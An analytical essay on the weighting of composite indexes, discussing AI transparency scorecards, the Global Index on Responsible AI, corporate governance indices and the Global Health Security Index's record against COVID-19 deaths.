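OpenAI's score falls by more than half if unknowns count as zero. Its range overlaps almost completely with Anthropic's, so the pilot can show that OpenAI has documented more, but not which company gives the public more influence. Median coverage among the rated organisations was only about 18%, so most of the others have even wider ranges.

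Leaving out unknowns also changes the weights. If a dimension has ten indicators and coders can score only four for a company, each of the four counts for 25% of the dimension instead of 10%. If they can score only two for another company, each counts for 50%. The known-only score therefore weights the same indicator differently for different companies, even though the published weights are equal.

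The known-only score can reward companies for disclosing less. A company that documents only its two best practices out of ten might score 1.0, while a competitor that documents all ten, with an average of 0.6, would score 0.6. If unknowns count as zero, the first company's score falls to 0.2 and the competitor's stays at 0.6. Mushkani recommends the evidence score for buyers and for decisions where safety matters, and the known-only score with its full range for research. That seems right, since a buyer can ask a supplier to publish what is missing.

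The method must clearly distinguish "unknown" from zero, but Mushkani's general scoring guide makes this difficult by giving a zero when there is "no verifiable artifact". Suppose one coder scores four of ten indicators, with an average of 0.32, and marks the other six unknown. An equally careful coder could find the same lack of evidence but record two of those six as zeros, which would lower the known-only score to 0.21 and leave the evidence score at 0.13.

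### The case for equal weights, and the case against

Anyone can check a company's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index from a list of yes-or-no answers, and a company that disputes its score can point to the exact indicator. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time, compared with 76% in the White House study, whose indicators included questions as broad as whether a company "advances privacy". Narrow questions explain much of this agreement, but equal weights also help by removing arguments over how much each indicator should count.

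Equal weights also make favouritism harder. Stanford's AI institute, which houses the index, has partnerships with IBM and Google, and IBM ranked first in the index. The researchers disclose the partnerships and say these did not affect the scores. Because every indicator is worth one point, nobody could have favoured IBM by giving more weight to the indicators on which it does well.

The choice of indicators could still favour a company if the list included ones it already met. To guard against this, the researchers had outside experts review the 2025 list before any company was scored. They also gave companies sample answers, and IBM followed the format of those samples almost throughout. That made its report easy to score and may have earned it some points that a less diligent company with similar practices would have missed.

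Equal weights are also a reasonable default when nobody knows which indicators matter most, and research in other fields has found that they can predict outcomes nearly as well as weights fitted to data. They suit this index better than they would a safety rating, because the index is meant to measure disclosure, not to forecast accidents.

Some disclosures are worth more than others. A company gets one point for publishing a roadmap of upcoming products and one for testing its model's risks before release and publishing the results alongside the model. Nine of the 13 companies published a roadmap, but only four published their risk test results on time. Roadmaps help attract investors and customers, while risk test results can expose a company to lawsuits. If every point has the same value, a company that wants a higher score will start with the easiest disclosures, which are often the ones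 the public needs least.

A publisher could fix the worst of this without setting 100 different weights. Mushkani advises buyers to require a minimum score in each dimension as well as overall, and the transparency index's researchers could set a similar condition for a few vital disclosures. If they capped the total at 50 for any company that did not publish risk tests when it released its model, IBM, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their scores. Writer would fall from 72 to 50, and AI21 Labs would take second place. The researchers would have to defend their choice of vital disclosures, but they could keep equal weights for the other indicators.

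## The Global Index on Responsible AI: one set of weights for every country

The Global Index on Responsible AI rates governments instead of companies, and it applies the same weights to 135 countries and territories, whatever their wealth or political system. The Global Center on AI Governance, in South Africa, published the second edition in 2026. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, and *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Norway came first with 75.3 out of 100, and South Sudan came last with 4.0. The average score was about 35.

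### What each indicator counts for

The index has 38 indicators. One is a penalty, and the other 37 belong to five dimensions worth 20% each. Every dimension has three parts, called pillars. AI policy (official rules and government programmes) counts for 60% of the dimension, "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law for 30%, and the work of civil society organisations such as unions and advocacy groups for 10%.

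Children's rights is one of three policy indicators in its dimension, so its overall weight is 20% × 60% × 1/3, or 4%. Human oversight of AI is one of four in its dimension, so it gets 20% × 60% × 1/4, or 3%.

| Dimension | Each policy indicator | Civil society indicator | Each enabling condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and diversity | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Ethics and sustainability | 3% | 2% | 3% |
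| Labour and skills | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Trust and safety | 3% | 2% | 1.2% |
| AI use in public service | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Some of the resulting weights are odd. The share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources counts for 3%, because it is one of only two enabling conditions under ethics and sustainability. Human oversight of AI also counts for 3%, while data protection, which splits 6% equally with four other indicators, counts for only 1.2%.

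### Where 60, 10 and 30 came from

The OECD's handbook on composite indicators, written with the European Commission, describes several alternatives to equal weights. Statistical methods take the weights from the data. Principal components analysis, for example, finds indicators that rise and fall together and weights them by how much of the variation they explain. This limits double counting but ignores how important each indicator is. Another method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that produce its highest score. No country can then complain that the weights don't suit it, but two countries' scores may depend on different indicators. Publishers can also ask people to set the weights, as in budget allocation.

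The first edition of the Global Index, in 2024, set its weights by budget allocation. Its core team divided 100 points among three pillars, considering their relevance to responsible AI, their relevance to policy and the reliability of the data. Government rules and government actions together got 80 points, and non-state actors got 20.

Adeleke and colleagues based the second edition's weights on internal discussions and continuity with the first edition. They merged the two government pillars, dropped universities and companies from the third pillar, and gave 30% of the weight to enabling conditions. Keeping the old ratio of four to one would have split the remaining 70% into 56% for policy and 14% for civil society, but they chose 60% and 10% because civil society influences policy only indirectly and the data on it vary more between countries. Their weights therefore mix importance with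 evidence quality, much as Stein-Perlman's did for AI companies, though Adeleke and colleagues state both reasons.

The 60% weight rests on the claim that government policy is "the primary driver of responsible AI outcomes", which is a claim about predictive validity. It may be right, but Adeleke and colleagues call it an assumption and do not test it, and their index does not measure whether policies work. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates countries' preparedness for the possibility of conscious AI, cites the handbook as accepting expert weights when theory gives substantive reasons for unequal ones. The reasons Adeleke and colleagues give support weighting policy most and civil society least, but they would equally support other weights in that order, such as 50%, 35% and 15%.

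An index with a different purpose can reverse these priorities. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index measures countries' capacity in AI, and its 2023 weights were 26% for research and only 4% for government strategy, according to *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024).

### Binding laws and training workshops

Adams and colleagues treat the shortage of enforceable rules as one of their main findings. If each topic that a country's rules or strategies cover counts as one case, 78% of the cases in developing countries are non-binding, compared with 42% in developed countries.

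This difference has little effect on a country's score. A country can earn 22 points on each policy indicator, 16 for its framework (a law, policy, strategy or guideline) and 6 for government initiatives. A binding framework earns one point more than a non-binding one of the same kind. Each initiative adds two points, up to a limit of three initiatives, so one workshop can add twice as many points as making a framework binding. Workshops and training courses are among the most common initiatives. If a country had non-binding frameworks on all 17 policy topics and made them all binding, its overall score would rise by at most 2.7 points.

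Whether a country has adopted a document matters much more. A non-binding policy or strategy starts with at least 10 points, while a draft starts with 1. A country's score can fall when it adds a second framework on the same topic, because the index averages the two scores. A country whose law earns 15 points would drop to 11.5 if researchers also recorded a guideline worth 8.

In a foreword to the report, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation writes that developing countries lack bargaining power because they must regulate technologies that they depend on and cannot yet replace. A heavy weight on binding law would lower their scores for that, which is a reason to score non-binding rules leniently. But someone whom an AI system wrongly refuses a benefit can't rely on a strategy document in court, so a score that hardly separates binding law from non-binding rules is a poor measure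 of that person's protection.

European Union members have a different advantage, because the index credits them with EU law on ten policy indicators that together carry 33% of the overall weight. Frameworks account for 16 of the 22 points on each indicator, so EU law alone could add up to 24 points to a member state's overall score. Forty-five countries score less than that in total. The credit is fair if the index measures how well the law protects people, because EU law applies in Bulgaria as much as in Germany, but it is less fair if the index measures what each government has done.

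Levy Yeyati (2025) argues that AI readiness indexes reward formal strategies and patents but overlook informal economies and more adaptive kinds of governance, which disadvantages Latin America and the Caribbean. Levy Yeyati proposes two indexes, a common baseline for every country and another for capacities that depend on local context. The second edition of the Global Index, published after that paper, also rewards formal documents, but South and Central America does fairly well, with a higher average than Asia and Oceania. The Caribbean does much worse.

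### AI governance or general development?

All 15 enabling conditions come from existing international datasets, and a researcher could score them all for a country that had never used AI. They include the price of phones for the poorest 40% of people, the gender gap in mobile internet, peace, labour rights and public services. Some are clearly relevant to AI, since a right to challenge an automated decision is hard to use without working courts. Others mostly reflect a country's wealth and history, which are outside an AI ministry's control.

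Nigeria scores higher than Austria on AI policy (51 to 49) and on civil society. Yet Austria ranks 20th and Nigeria 38th, because Austria scores 90 on enabling conditions and Nigeria scores 42.

The index still measures more than development. Before penalties, European countries score about 34 points more than African ones on average, and AI policy accounts for about 21 of those points, close to its official share of 60%. The problem is at the bottom of the table, where most countries have almost no AI policy and their order mainly reflects their institutions, infrastructure and peace. Among the 23 lowest-ranked countries, only Somalia scores above 4 on the AI policy pillar. It scores 9.6 but ranks 124th, behind Liberia, which scores zero.

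The Democratic Republic of the Congo also scores zero on AI policy, but gets 17 for ethics and sustainability, its best dimension. Nearly all of those points must come from the rule of law and low-carbon electricity, and the country gets almost all its power from hydroelectric dams.

The first edition instead used these conditions as coefficients that adjusted the pillar scores, so a country could not earn points for good courts if it had no policy for them to enforce. Adeleke and colleagues say that adding the conditions as a separate pillar makes the index easier to interpret. But they include the conditions because these shape the "feasibility and effectiveness" of responsible AI governance, which is a better argument for multiplying than for adding. With the conditions added, Kosovo gets 18.6 points with no AI policy and ranks one place above Tajikistan, which scores 10.6 on policy.

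### Countries with little public evidence

The index treats missing evidence in two ways. If researchers find no public sign of an AI policy, the country gets zero for it. If an international dataset leaves a country out, the index usually uses the average for countries of similar income in the same region. Kosovo has no data for 7 of the 15 enabling conditions, the pillar that supplies 98% of its score, so much of that score depends on data from other countries in its region.

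When the ranking was recalculated without these estimates, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved ten or more places. Kosovo is not among the countries listed as moving four or more. Leaving a gap empty is still a guess, because it in effect gives the country the average of its other scores in the same dimension and pillar. The paper favors borrowing from similar countries, since those figures at least measure the same thing.

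The researchers worked in local languages, and several layers of reviewers checked their findings. Both steps should have reduced the number of policies they missed, but they help little if a government publishes nothing.

The penalty has the opposite problem, because a lack of evidence helps the government. It covers seven categories of AI use that the Index classes as unacceptable, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and discriminatory public services. A government with a documented case in one category loses 4% of its score. The loss is 7% for two categories, 9% for three, and 10% for four or more.

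Thirty-five countries lost points, and the published scores imply that only the Netherlands and China received the full 10% deduction. Turkmenistan, one of the world's most closed states, lost no points. Researchers documented cases in 10 of 32 European countries but only 3 of 39 African ones. African governments may use less AI, but there may also be fewer journalists and campaigners with the means to investigate it.

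Adams and colleagues acknowledge this detection bias, and reply that the variety of countries on the list shows that such evidence can be collected. That is a good reason to keep looking, but the absence of a case in Turkmenistan still isn't comparable to the absence of one in Norway.

Because the penalty is a percentage, it also takes more points from countries that otherwise do well. The penalty for a single category took 2.3 points from Australia and 0.5 from Myanmar. Adeleke and colleagues write in one place that the penalty stops strong performance elsewhere from offsetting such failures, and in another that it stops strong performance from *fully* offsetting them. The second wording is more accurate, since the Netherlands ranks fifth despite its penalty.

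The penalty decided first place. Without it, the Netherlands would have led with 77.2 points, followed by France with 75.6 and Norway with 75.3. The penalty for one documented category would have been enough to put the Netherlands behind Norway. A government's use of AI against its own people belongs in an index like this, but readers should see the score before the penalty next to the final one.

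### How far the ranking moves

Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. Forty-two of these combine one of seven methods of putting indicators on a common scale, one of three sets of weights (the published ones, equal ones or random ones within a set range) and either an arithmetic or a geometric average. The other five ignore some of the index's structure and work from countries' ranks or from comparisons between pairs of countries.

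The top and bottom of the table hardly moved, and most of the large shifts were in the middle. Across the linear models, about a third of the countries shifted by five places or fewer and about two thirds by ten or fewer. The scores below are recomputed from the published pillar scores, with the three pillars weighted equally.

| | AI policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions | Published score and rank | Pillars weighted equally |
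|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 51 | 27 | 42 | 45.9 (38th) | 40.0 (46th) |
| China | 51 | 33 | 49 | 43.6 (42nd) | 39.8 (47th) |
| North Macedonia | 21 | 53 | 65 | 37.2 (58th) | 46.1 (32nd) |
| South Africa | 11 | 44 | 63 | 29.7 (77th) | 39.1 (49th) |

South Africa's government has published little AI policy, but its civil society is active and its institutions are fairly strong. Whether it belongs near Nigeria or 39 places below it depends almost entirely on how much weight government policy should get.

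The published ranges are 48th to 79th for South Africa, 31st to 62nd for North Macedonia and 40th to 72nd for China, the widest of all. The penalty probably caused China's fall to 72nd, which equal weights can't explain. One of the scaling methods bunches every country's score around 50, so a 10% deduction moves a country down many more places under that method.

Geometric averaging changed the ranking most, especially with equal weights, because it lowers the totals of countries with uneven pillar scores, and many countries score zero on at least one pillar. The test added 50 to every pillar score before averaging and subtracted it afterwards, so that a single zero would not reduce a country's total to zero. This adjustment makes the penalty for uneven scores much smaller. With the published weights, South Africa would lose about three points and Nigeria less than half a point.

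Adeleke and colleagues calculate their published ranges from 15 arithmetic models, dropping each country's best and worst result. They leave out the geometric averages, which they say keeps the ranges consistent with how they built the index. That is reasonable if a reader accepts that good courts can make up for missing AI policy, but the ranges are too narrow for anyone who doubts it. None of the 47 models removes the penalty either, so Norway's range of 1st to 1st makes its lead look safer than it is.

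The Global Index on Responsible AI says the sensitivity "should not be perceived as a weakness" because it shows the need for better data on civil society, which would allow a higher weight for that pillar in future. It also defends arithmetic averaging because AI policy is so new that most countries have gaps, and a method that punished every gap would tell readers little about early progress. The first point is a fair reason to improve the index and the second a fair reason to keep its present form, but neither makes the difference between 49th and 77th place more meaningful for South Africa today.

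Adeleke and colleagues call the audit independent, but Daniela Benavente, whom the index report thanks for its statistical review, co-wrote the methodology with six others. The calculations used an adapted version of a European Commission tool. Outsiders can repeat them because the data and scoring script are public.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

The audit also looked at how closely single indicators follow the score of their dimension, which connects to Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli's measure of influence, the share of a score's variation that would disappear, on average, if the indicator were held fixed. For an indicator x and a score S, it is:

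influence of x = variance of the average S at each value of x ÷ total variance of S

When the relationship is a straight line, the measure equals the squared correlation.

The ethics and sustainability score has a correlation of 0.93 with fairness and non-discrimination and 0.70 with environmental impact. Squaring these correlations gives influences of about 86% and 49%, although each indicator makes up 15% of the dimension. Adeleke and colleagues considered giving fairness less weight and environmental impact more, but kept the weights equal because that was simpler and easier to communicate. This seems defensible, since the index's other weights are already hard to explain.

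They also removed one indicator at a time to see how far countries moved. Removing low-carbon electricity changed ranks the most. Its correlation with the rule of law, the other enabling condition in its dimension, is only 0.14, so including it changes countries' ranks based on how they generate electricity.

### Leaving the weights to readers

The OECD (2026) published its own index, the OECD.AI Index, in February. It covers the OECD's 38 member countries. Its five components come from the five recommendations to governments in the OECD's AI principles, which the members had already adopted. The overview of the index explains these components and leaves the details of the method to a technical paper. The OECD developed the index with an expert group that met eight times over two years. The Global Index took advice from outside experts, but its own team made the final decisions on method.

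The OECD also says that its index is "not intended as a country ranking". *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of countries' control over AI, shows how to use the results without ranking countries. It compares each country's score on a component with the median for that component, so it needs no weights between components. A government can learn that it is strong on skills and weak on infrastructure without anyone deciding how many points on skills make up for a point lost on infrastructure.

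Stanford's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes an online tool that let users change the weight of every metric and watch the charts update. It had buttons for weighting all metrics equally, counting only national totals, or counting only figures per person. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) presents a later version that also has customisable features, but its headline ranking uses weights from a panel of experts. That ranking put the United States first for 2023, followed by China and the United Kingdom.

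Adjustable weights let readers test a ranking against their own priorities, although people can also use them to search for weights that move a particular country up the table. They would suit the Global Index well because it already publishes everything needed to build such a tool. For example, a reader who cares only about AI policy could give the other two pillars zero weight, which would lower Kosovo's score from 18.6 to 0.

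## Corporate governance and pandemic preparedness ratings: weights tested against outcomes

No publisher of the five AI scorecards chose its weights by checking which indicators predicted what companies or governments did later. Researchers have run that check on older ratings. Economists compared corporate governance scores with companies' later share prices, and health researchers compared a ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics with deaths from COVID-19.

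### One point for each provision

In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick scored about 1,500 large American companies on 24 rules that affect how easily shareholders can control or replace managers. A company got one point for each rule that favoured managers, so a high score meant weak shareholder rights. They admitted that equal weights did not reflect how much each rule mattered, but used them because anyone could reproduce the index and because they did not have to judge in advance which rules did harm.

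A dollar invested in September 1990 in the companies with the strongest shareholder rights (5 points or fewer) would have grown to $7.07 by the end of 1999, compared with $3.39 for the companies with the weakest rights (14 points or more). Some of that gap could come from the kinds of company in each group, so the researchers subtracted what an investor could have earned by betting on the overall market, company size, cheap shares and recent winners. The remaining gap, which economists call an abnormal return, was 8.5% a year.

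They also looked at Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by the value recorded in its accounts. In 1990, Q was about 0.02 lower for each extra point on the index, after adjusting for industry and other differences. By 1999, the difference was 0.11 per point.

Gompers and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap in performance. Managers who are hard to remove may waste money, and investors in 1990 may have underestimated how much. Managers who expected trouble may have adopted the rules to protect their jobs. Or companies with many such rules may have differed in some other way that affected performance in the 1990s. The researchers found no sign that managers had expected trouble. Companies with weak shareholder rights did spend more on investment and acquisitions, which fits the first explanation, but other observable differences between companies explained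 up to a third of the gap.

### Six provisions instead of 24

*What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2009) in effect raised the weight of six provisions from 1/24 to 1/6 and cut the other 18 to zero. Four of the six limit shareholders' votes: staggered boards, where usually only a third of directors come up for election each year, and three obstacles to changing the bylaws, changing the charter or approving a merger. The other two are poison pills, which stop a hostile bidder from buying a large stake, and golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover.

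The researchers chose the six provisions that shareholders had most consistently voted against in 2003 and 2004, then asked six takeover lawyers whether the choice was plausible. Searching for the best correlations instead would have favoured provisions that fitted the data by chance. But the votes came at the end of the study period, so the choice was not entirely independent of the data used to test it. Shareholders may have opposed these provisions because they had already seen companies with them do badly.

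Each additional provision among the six was associated with a company value about 4% lower on the researchers' measure, while the other 18 provisions together were not associated with lower value. An investor who bought shares in companies with none of the six and bet against companies with five or six would have earned an abnormal return of about 7% a year from 1990 to 2003.

Scores on the six-provision and 24-provision indices have a correlation of 0.74. If the other 18 provisions add no information about company value once the six are known, the longer index's correlation with company value is only 74% as strong as the shorter one's. Bebchuk and colleagues thought commercial raters were including even more irrelevant indicators, since one used 61 elements and another more than 600. Indicators that don't matter reduce the weight given to those that do, and a company can raise its score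 by improving on the ones that don't matter.

They still gave each of the six provisions one point. Their regressions estimated each provision's effect separately, but they warned against reading much into the differences because companies with one provision tended to have others, which made the effects hard to separate.

It is also unclear whether the provisions lower a company's value or whether struggling companies adopt them. Scores in 1990 predicted lower value a decade later, even after accounting for value in 1990, and companies that added provisions tended to lose value. Both findings are consistent with the provisions doing harm, but they don't prove it. Forecasts can use the scores without settling the direction of cause, but it matters a great deal to a board deciding whether dropping its poison pill would help. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) describes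 later evidence that casts doubt on studies using the six-provision index, and disputes that stronger shareholder rights always mean better governance.

### Why the link with share returns disappeared

Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010) repeated the test on later data in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*. From 1990 to 1999, buying well-governed companies and betting against badly governed ones earned an abnormal return of between 0.49% and 1.23% a month, depending on the index and whether larger companies counted for more. From 2000 to 2008, none of these strategies earned an abnormal return distinguishable from zero. The link between governance and Tobin's Q persisted.

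This makes sense if investors had learned to expect badly governed companies to earn less. A share's return depends on how the company does compared with what investors expected when they bought it. If they already expect low earnings, they pay less for the shares, and the later returns look normal. Governance could then matter as much as ever to a company's value and still be useless for picking shares.

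Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang found several signs that the market was learning about corporate governance. Newspaper coverage, resolutions from institutional investors and academic research on governance all rose sharply around the early 2000s. Until the end of 2001, the market reacted more favourably to the earnings announcements of well-governed companies, suggesting that their results were better than investors had expected. After that, the difference disappeared. The researchers estimate that the market had learned enough by about October 2001.

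In *Does Corporate Governance Matter for Equity Returns?*, Diavatopoulos and Fodor attribute part of the 1990s result to large companies and the bubble in technology shares, and find that the relationship later reversed. The original study's figures give this explanation some support. From May 1995 to December 1999, the gap between the two groups of companies was 0.75% a month when larger companies counted for more and 0.04% when every company counted equally, though both estimates are imprecise.

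Bebchuk and colleagues removed "new economy" companies from their data and still found a difference between the two periods. They also added other known sources of risk to the model, but these could not fully explain why the link appeared and then vanished. The bubble probably inflated the early returns, but it does not obviously explain the change in reactions to earnings announcements.

Weights fitted to share returns in the 1990s would have stopped predicting returns within a few years, while weights fitted to company value would have stayed predictive for longer. Changes in the law can also make an indicator obsolete. In the late 1980s, some state takeover laws gave managers real protection. Those laws hardly mattered once courts had allowed boards to rely on poison pills, but companies covered by them still got points on the 24-provision index. A publisher who justifies a weight by its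 predictive power should therefore say which years the evidence comes from and test the weight again on later years.

### Commercial ratings

Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010), in *Rating the ratings*, tested whether governance ratings that investors paid for predicted accounting restatements, shareholder lawsuits, operating performance, company value and share returns. According to IR Impact's *Rating the ratings* (2008), they took ratings issued in 2005 by RiskMetrics, GovernanceMetrics International, the Corporate Library and Audit Integrity, and followed the rated companies through 2007.

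The ratings did not predict these outcomes well enough to support the raters' claims. Larcker said in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the study that the correlations that existed were very small "and did not appear to be useful". *Rating the Ratings* also found little or no relation between RiskMetrics' governance ratings and its advice to shareholders on how to vote. One would expect some relation if RiskMetrics had trusted its ratings as a guide to good governance.

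Two years is a short time to observe lawsuits and restatements, which most companies avoid in any given year. The test also can't show whether a rating failed because its publisher weighted the indicators badly, for example by giving too much weight to board structure, because none of the indicators had predictive value, or because the raters scored useful indicators badly. Still, companies that sell ratings as forecasts should have to show that the forecasts work, and these companies' ratings did poorly on the test.

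### How much of the disagreement comes from weights

Investors also buy sustainability ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The agencies that produce these ratings often disagree. An early version of one study found an average correlation of 0.61 between the ratings of five agencies, according to MIT Sloan.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, sorted six rating agencies' indicators into a common set of categories. They then split the disagreement between the agencies' ratings into scope (which categories an agency covers), measurement (how it scores a company within a category) and weight. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weight. An agency's overall opinion of a company also seemed to affect its scores in particular categories, so apparently separate scores may partly reflect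 the same general impression.

These figures are consistent with the comparison between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, which disagreed about Google DeepMind and Meta mainly because they looked at different evidence. But 6% probably understates how much the choice of weights matters, because an agency that leaves out a category is also giving it a weight of zero.

The split also can't show which agency is right, because six agencies could agree on every weight and still give too much weight to something that predicts nothing. Testing for that requires comparing the ratings with a later outcome, such as pollution fines or workplace deaths.

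### Fitting two weights to an outcome

With outcome data, a statistician can calculate the weights that would have predicted the outcome best. Suppose a rater scores companies on the quality of their audits and of their boards. Audit scores have a correlation of 0.5 with avoiding a later accounting scandal, board scores have a correlation of 0.4, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. (The numbers are invented.)

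If both scores have the same spread, the best weights are:

audit weight = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.6²) = 0.26 ÷ 0.64 = 0.41

board weight = (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.6²) = 0.10 ÷ 0.64 = 0.16

The subtraction removes the information that the two scores share. Board scores predict the outcome four fifths as well as audit scores do, but get less than two fifths as much weight, because audit scores already contain much of the same information. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 72% for audit scores and 28% for board scores.

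The combined score's correlation with the outcome is the square root of 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.4, or about 0.52. With equal weights, the correlation is (0.5 + 0.4) ÷ √(2 + 2 × 0.6), or about 0.50.

| Weight on audit | Weight on board | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (fitted) | 28% (fitted) | 0.52 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 28% | 72% | 0.47 |

Reversing the weights lowers predictive accuracy by only 0.05, because the two scores overlap so much that any mixture of them contains most of the same information. But companies with uneven scores could still change rank, so the weights may still matter to the companies rated.

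The fitted weights are best only if the correlations are right, and a rater has to estimate those from a limited number of companies. With 20 companies, board scores would look like the better predictor roughly a quarter of the time by chance alone. If the rater's estimates swapped the two correlations, the calculated weights would be 28% for audit and 72% for boards. On new companies, a score with these weights would have a correlation of 0.47 with the outcome, lower than that of an equally weighted score.

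### Dawes's case for simple weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, presented evidence that a formula can predict numerical outcomes better than experts' intuition even if its weights are not the ones that best predict the outcome. Dawes called such formulas "improper". Their weights are chosen in some other way, for example by making them all equal. Earlier research had shown that "proper" formulas, which use the best-predicting weights, beat experts at predicting outcomes such as graduate students' grades.

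In one of his examples, recounted in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The formula gives sex a weight of +1 and arguments a weight of −1, and neither weight was fitted to data. Someone still has to choose two relevant things to count and know which one is good for a marriage.

Collins's *Model complexity* explains the success of equal weights as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are usually somewhat wrong, but they don't change from sample to sample. Fitted weights can be closer to the truth on average, but they vary between samples, especially small ones. With data on thousands of companies, fitted weights vary little and equal weights lose their advantage.

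*Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) cites Daniel Kahneman's summary of what equal weighting requires: each score must have some validity for predicting the outcome, and the scores must be on comparable scales. Governance ratings often fail to meet the first condition. If one indicator has a correlation of 0.5 with an outcome, and a publisher adds three that are unrelated to the outcome or to any other indicator, the equally weighted average of the four has a correlation of only 0.25. The 18 extra provisions in the corporate governance index weakened it less than that, because companies that had them also tended to have the six that mattered.

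Equal weights also do badly when one indicator is far better than the rest. If two unrelated indicators have correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 with the outcome, fitted weights give a combined correlation of 0.71, but equal weights give only 0.57. A publisher would do better to use the good indicator alone than to weight both equally. If higher scores on an indicator predict worse outcomes, adding it at any positive weight makes the forecast worse. Gompers and colleagues avoided this problem with secret ballots and cumulative voting, which strengthen shareholders, by giving companies a point for each one they lacked.

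No weights, fitted or equal, will work well if the outcome doesn't depend on a sum of the indicators. A company with excellent auditors and an honest board can still collapse because one trader hid losses from both. When a single failure is enough to cause the harm, the lowest indicator score may predict it better than any average.

Dawes therefore gives publishers a good reason not to worry about whether an indicator deserves a weight of 20% or 25%, but he doesn't justify averaging 65 or 100 indicators without showing that each one is worth including. Noisy scoring can make that hard to show, even for an indicator that matters.

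### The best-prepared country

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and its partners published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019, around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The index uses public information to score 195 countries on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, on their health systems, on compliance with international norms, and on their "risk environment", which includes political stability, infrastructure and social conditions. A panel of experts weighted the six categories, giving detection and response 19.2% each and the risk environment the least, 12.8%.

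The United States came first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, with 83.5 out of 100. By the end of 2021, 40 of the 57 high-income countries in one large study had done better than the United States on a measure of age-adjusted excess deaths.

Early studies found the same problem across many countries. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the index with COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended, if anything, to have more deaths. The World Health Organization's preparedness evaluations did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* notes that, according to most published studies, the index failed its first test in a real pandemic.

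*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022), which covers major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, reports that the correlation between index scores and deaths per person reversed during the pandemic, although the scores had not changed. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's publishers would have hoped for. The early result alone could have suggested that the experts had chosen useless indicators or bad weights. However, the virus may have reached well-connected countries first, in which case a test in mid-2020 partly measured how much international travel a country had.

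### Which deaths to count

Reported deaths are a poor outcome for testing this index, because countries that prepare well also count deaths more completely. A country with many laboratories will identify more of its COVID-19 deaths than one where people die at home without a test. Laboratories also raise a country's score on the index, so a higher-scoring country can report more deaths even if no more people died there.

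Excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal years, avoid some of this problem because counting them doesn't require anyone to diagnose COVID-19. But they still depend on the age of the population. Rich countries tend to score well on preparedness ratings and have older populations, and older people were much more likely to die of the disease.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They took estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, and calculated a ratio for each country:

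ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if people of each age had died at the American rate

Suppose a country with an older population has 300 excess deaths per 100,000 people and a country with a younger population has 150. At American death rates for each age, the older country would have had 300 and the younger one 75. The ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1 for the older country and 2 for the younger one, so the younger country did worse for a population of its age, even though it had half as many deaths per person.

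The index's correlation with excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment, too weak to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 after it. Countries with higher scores therefore tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure. The link remained when Ledesma and colleagues accounted for national income.

They then replaced the Seattle institute's estimates with those of the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, and the link disappeared.

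| Study | Outcome | Correlation or link with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Deaths per million, to July 2020 | 0.31 |
| Goldschmidt, Europe | Deaths per person, early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| Goldschmidt, Europe | Deaths per person, by July 2021 | −0.55 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths, not adjusted for age | 0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths adjusted for age, Seattle estimates | −0.39 |
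| Ledesma and colleagues | Same, WHO or *Economist* estimates, accounting for income | None |

The disagreement comes largely from countries where most deaths went unrecorded. In countries scoring below 40 on the index, the Seattle institute's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's. Ledesma and colleagues prefer the Seattle institute's figures for two reasons. The other two sets of estimates follow reported deaths more closely, and postmortem studies in Africa found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as governments had reported.

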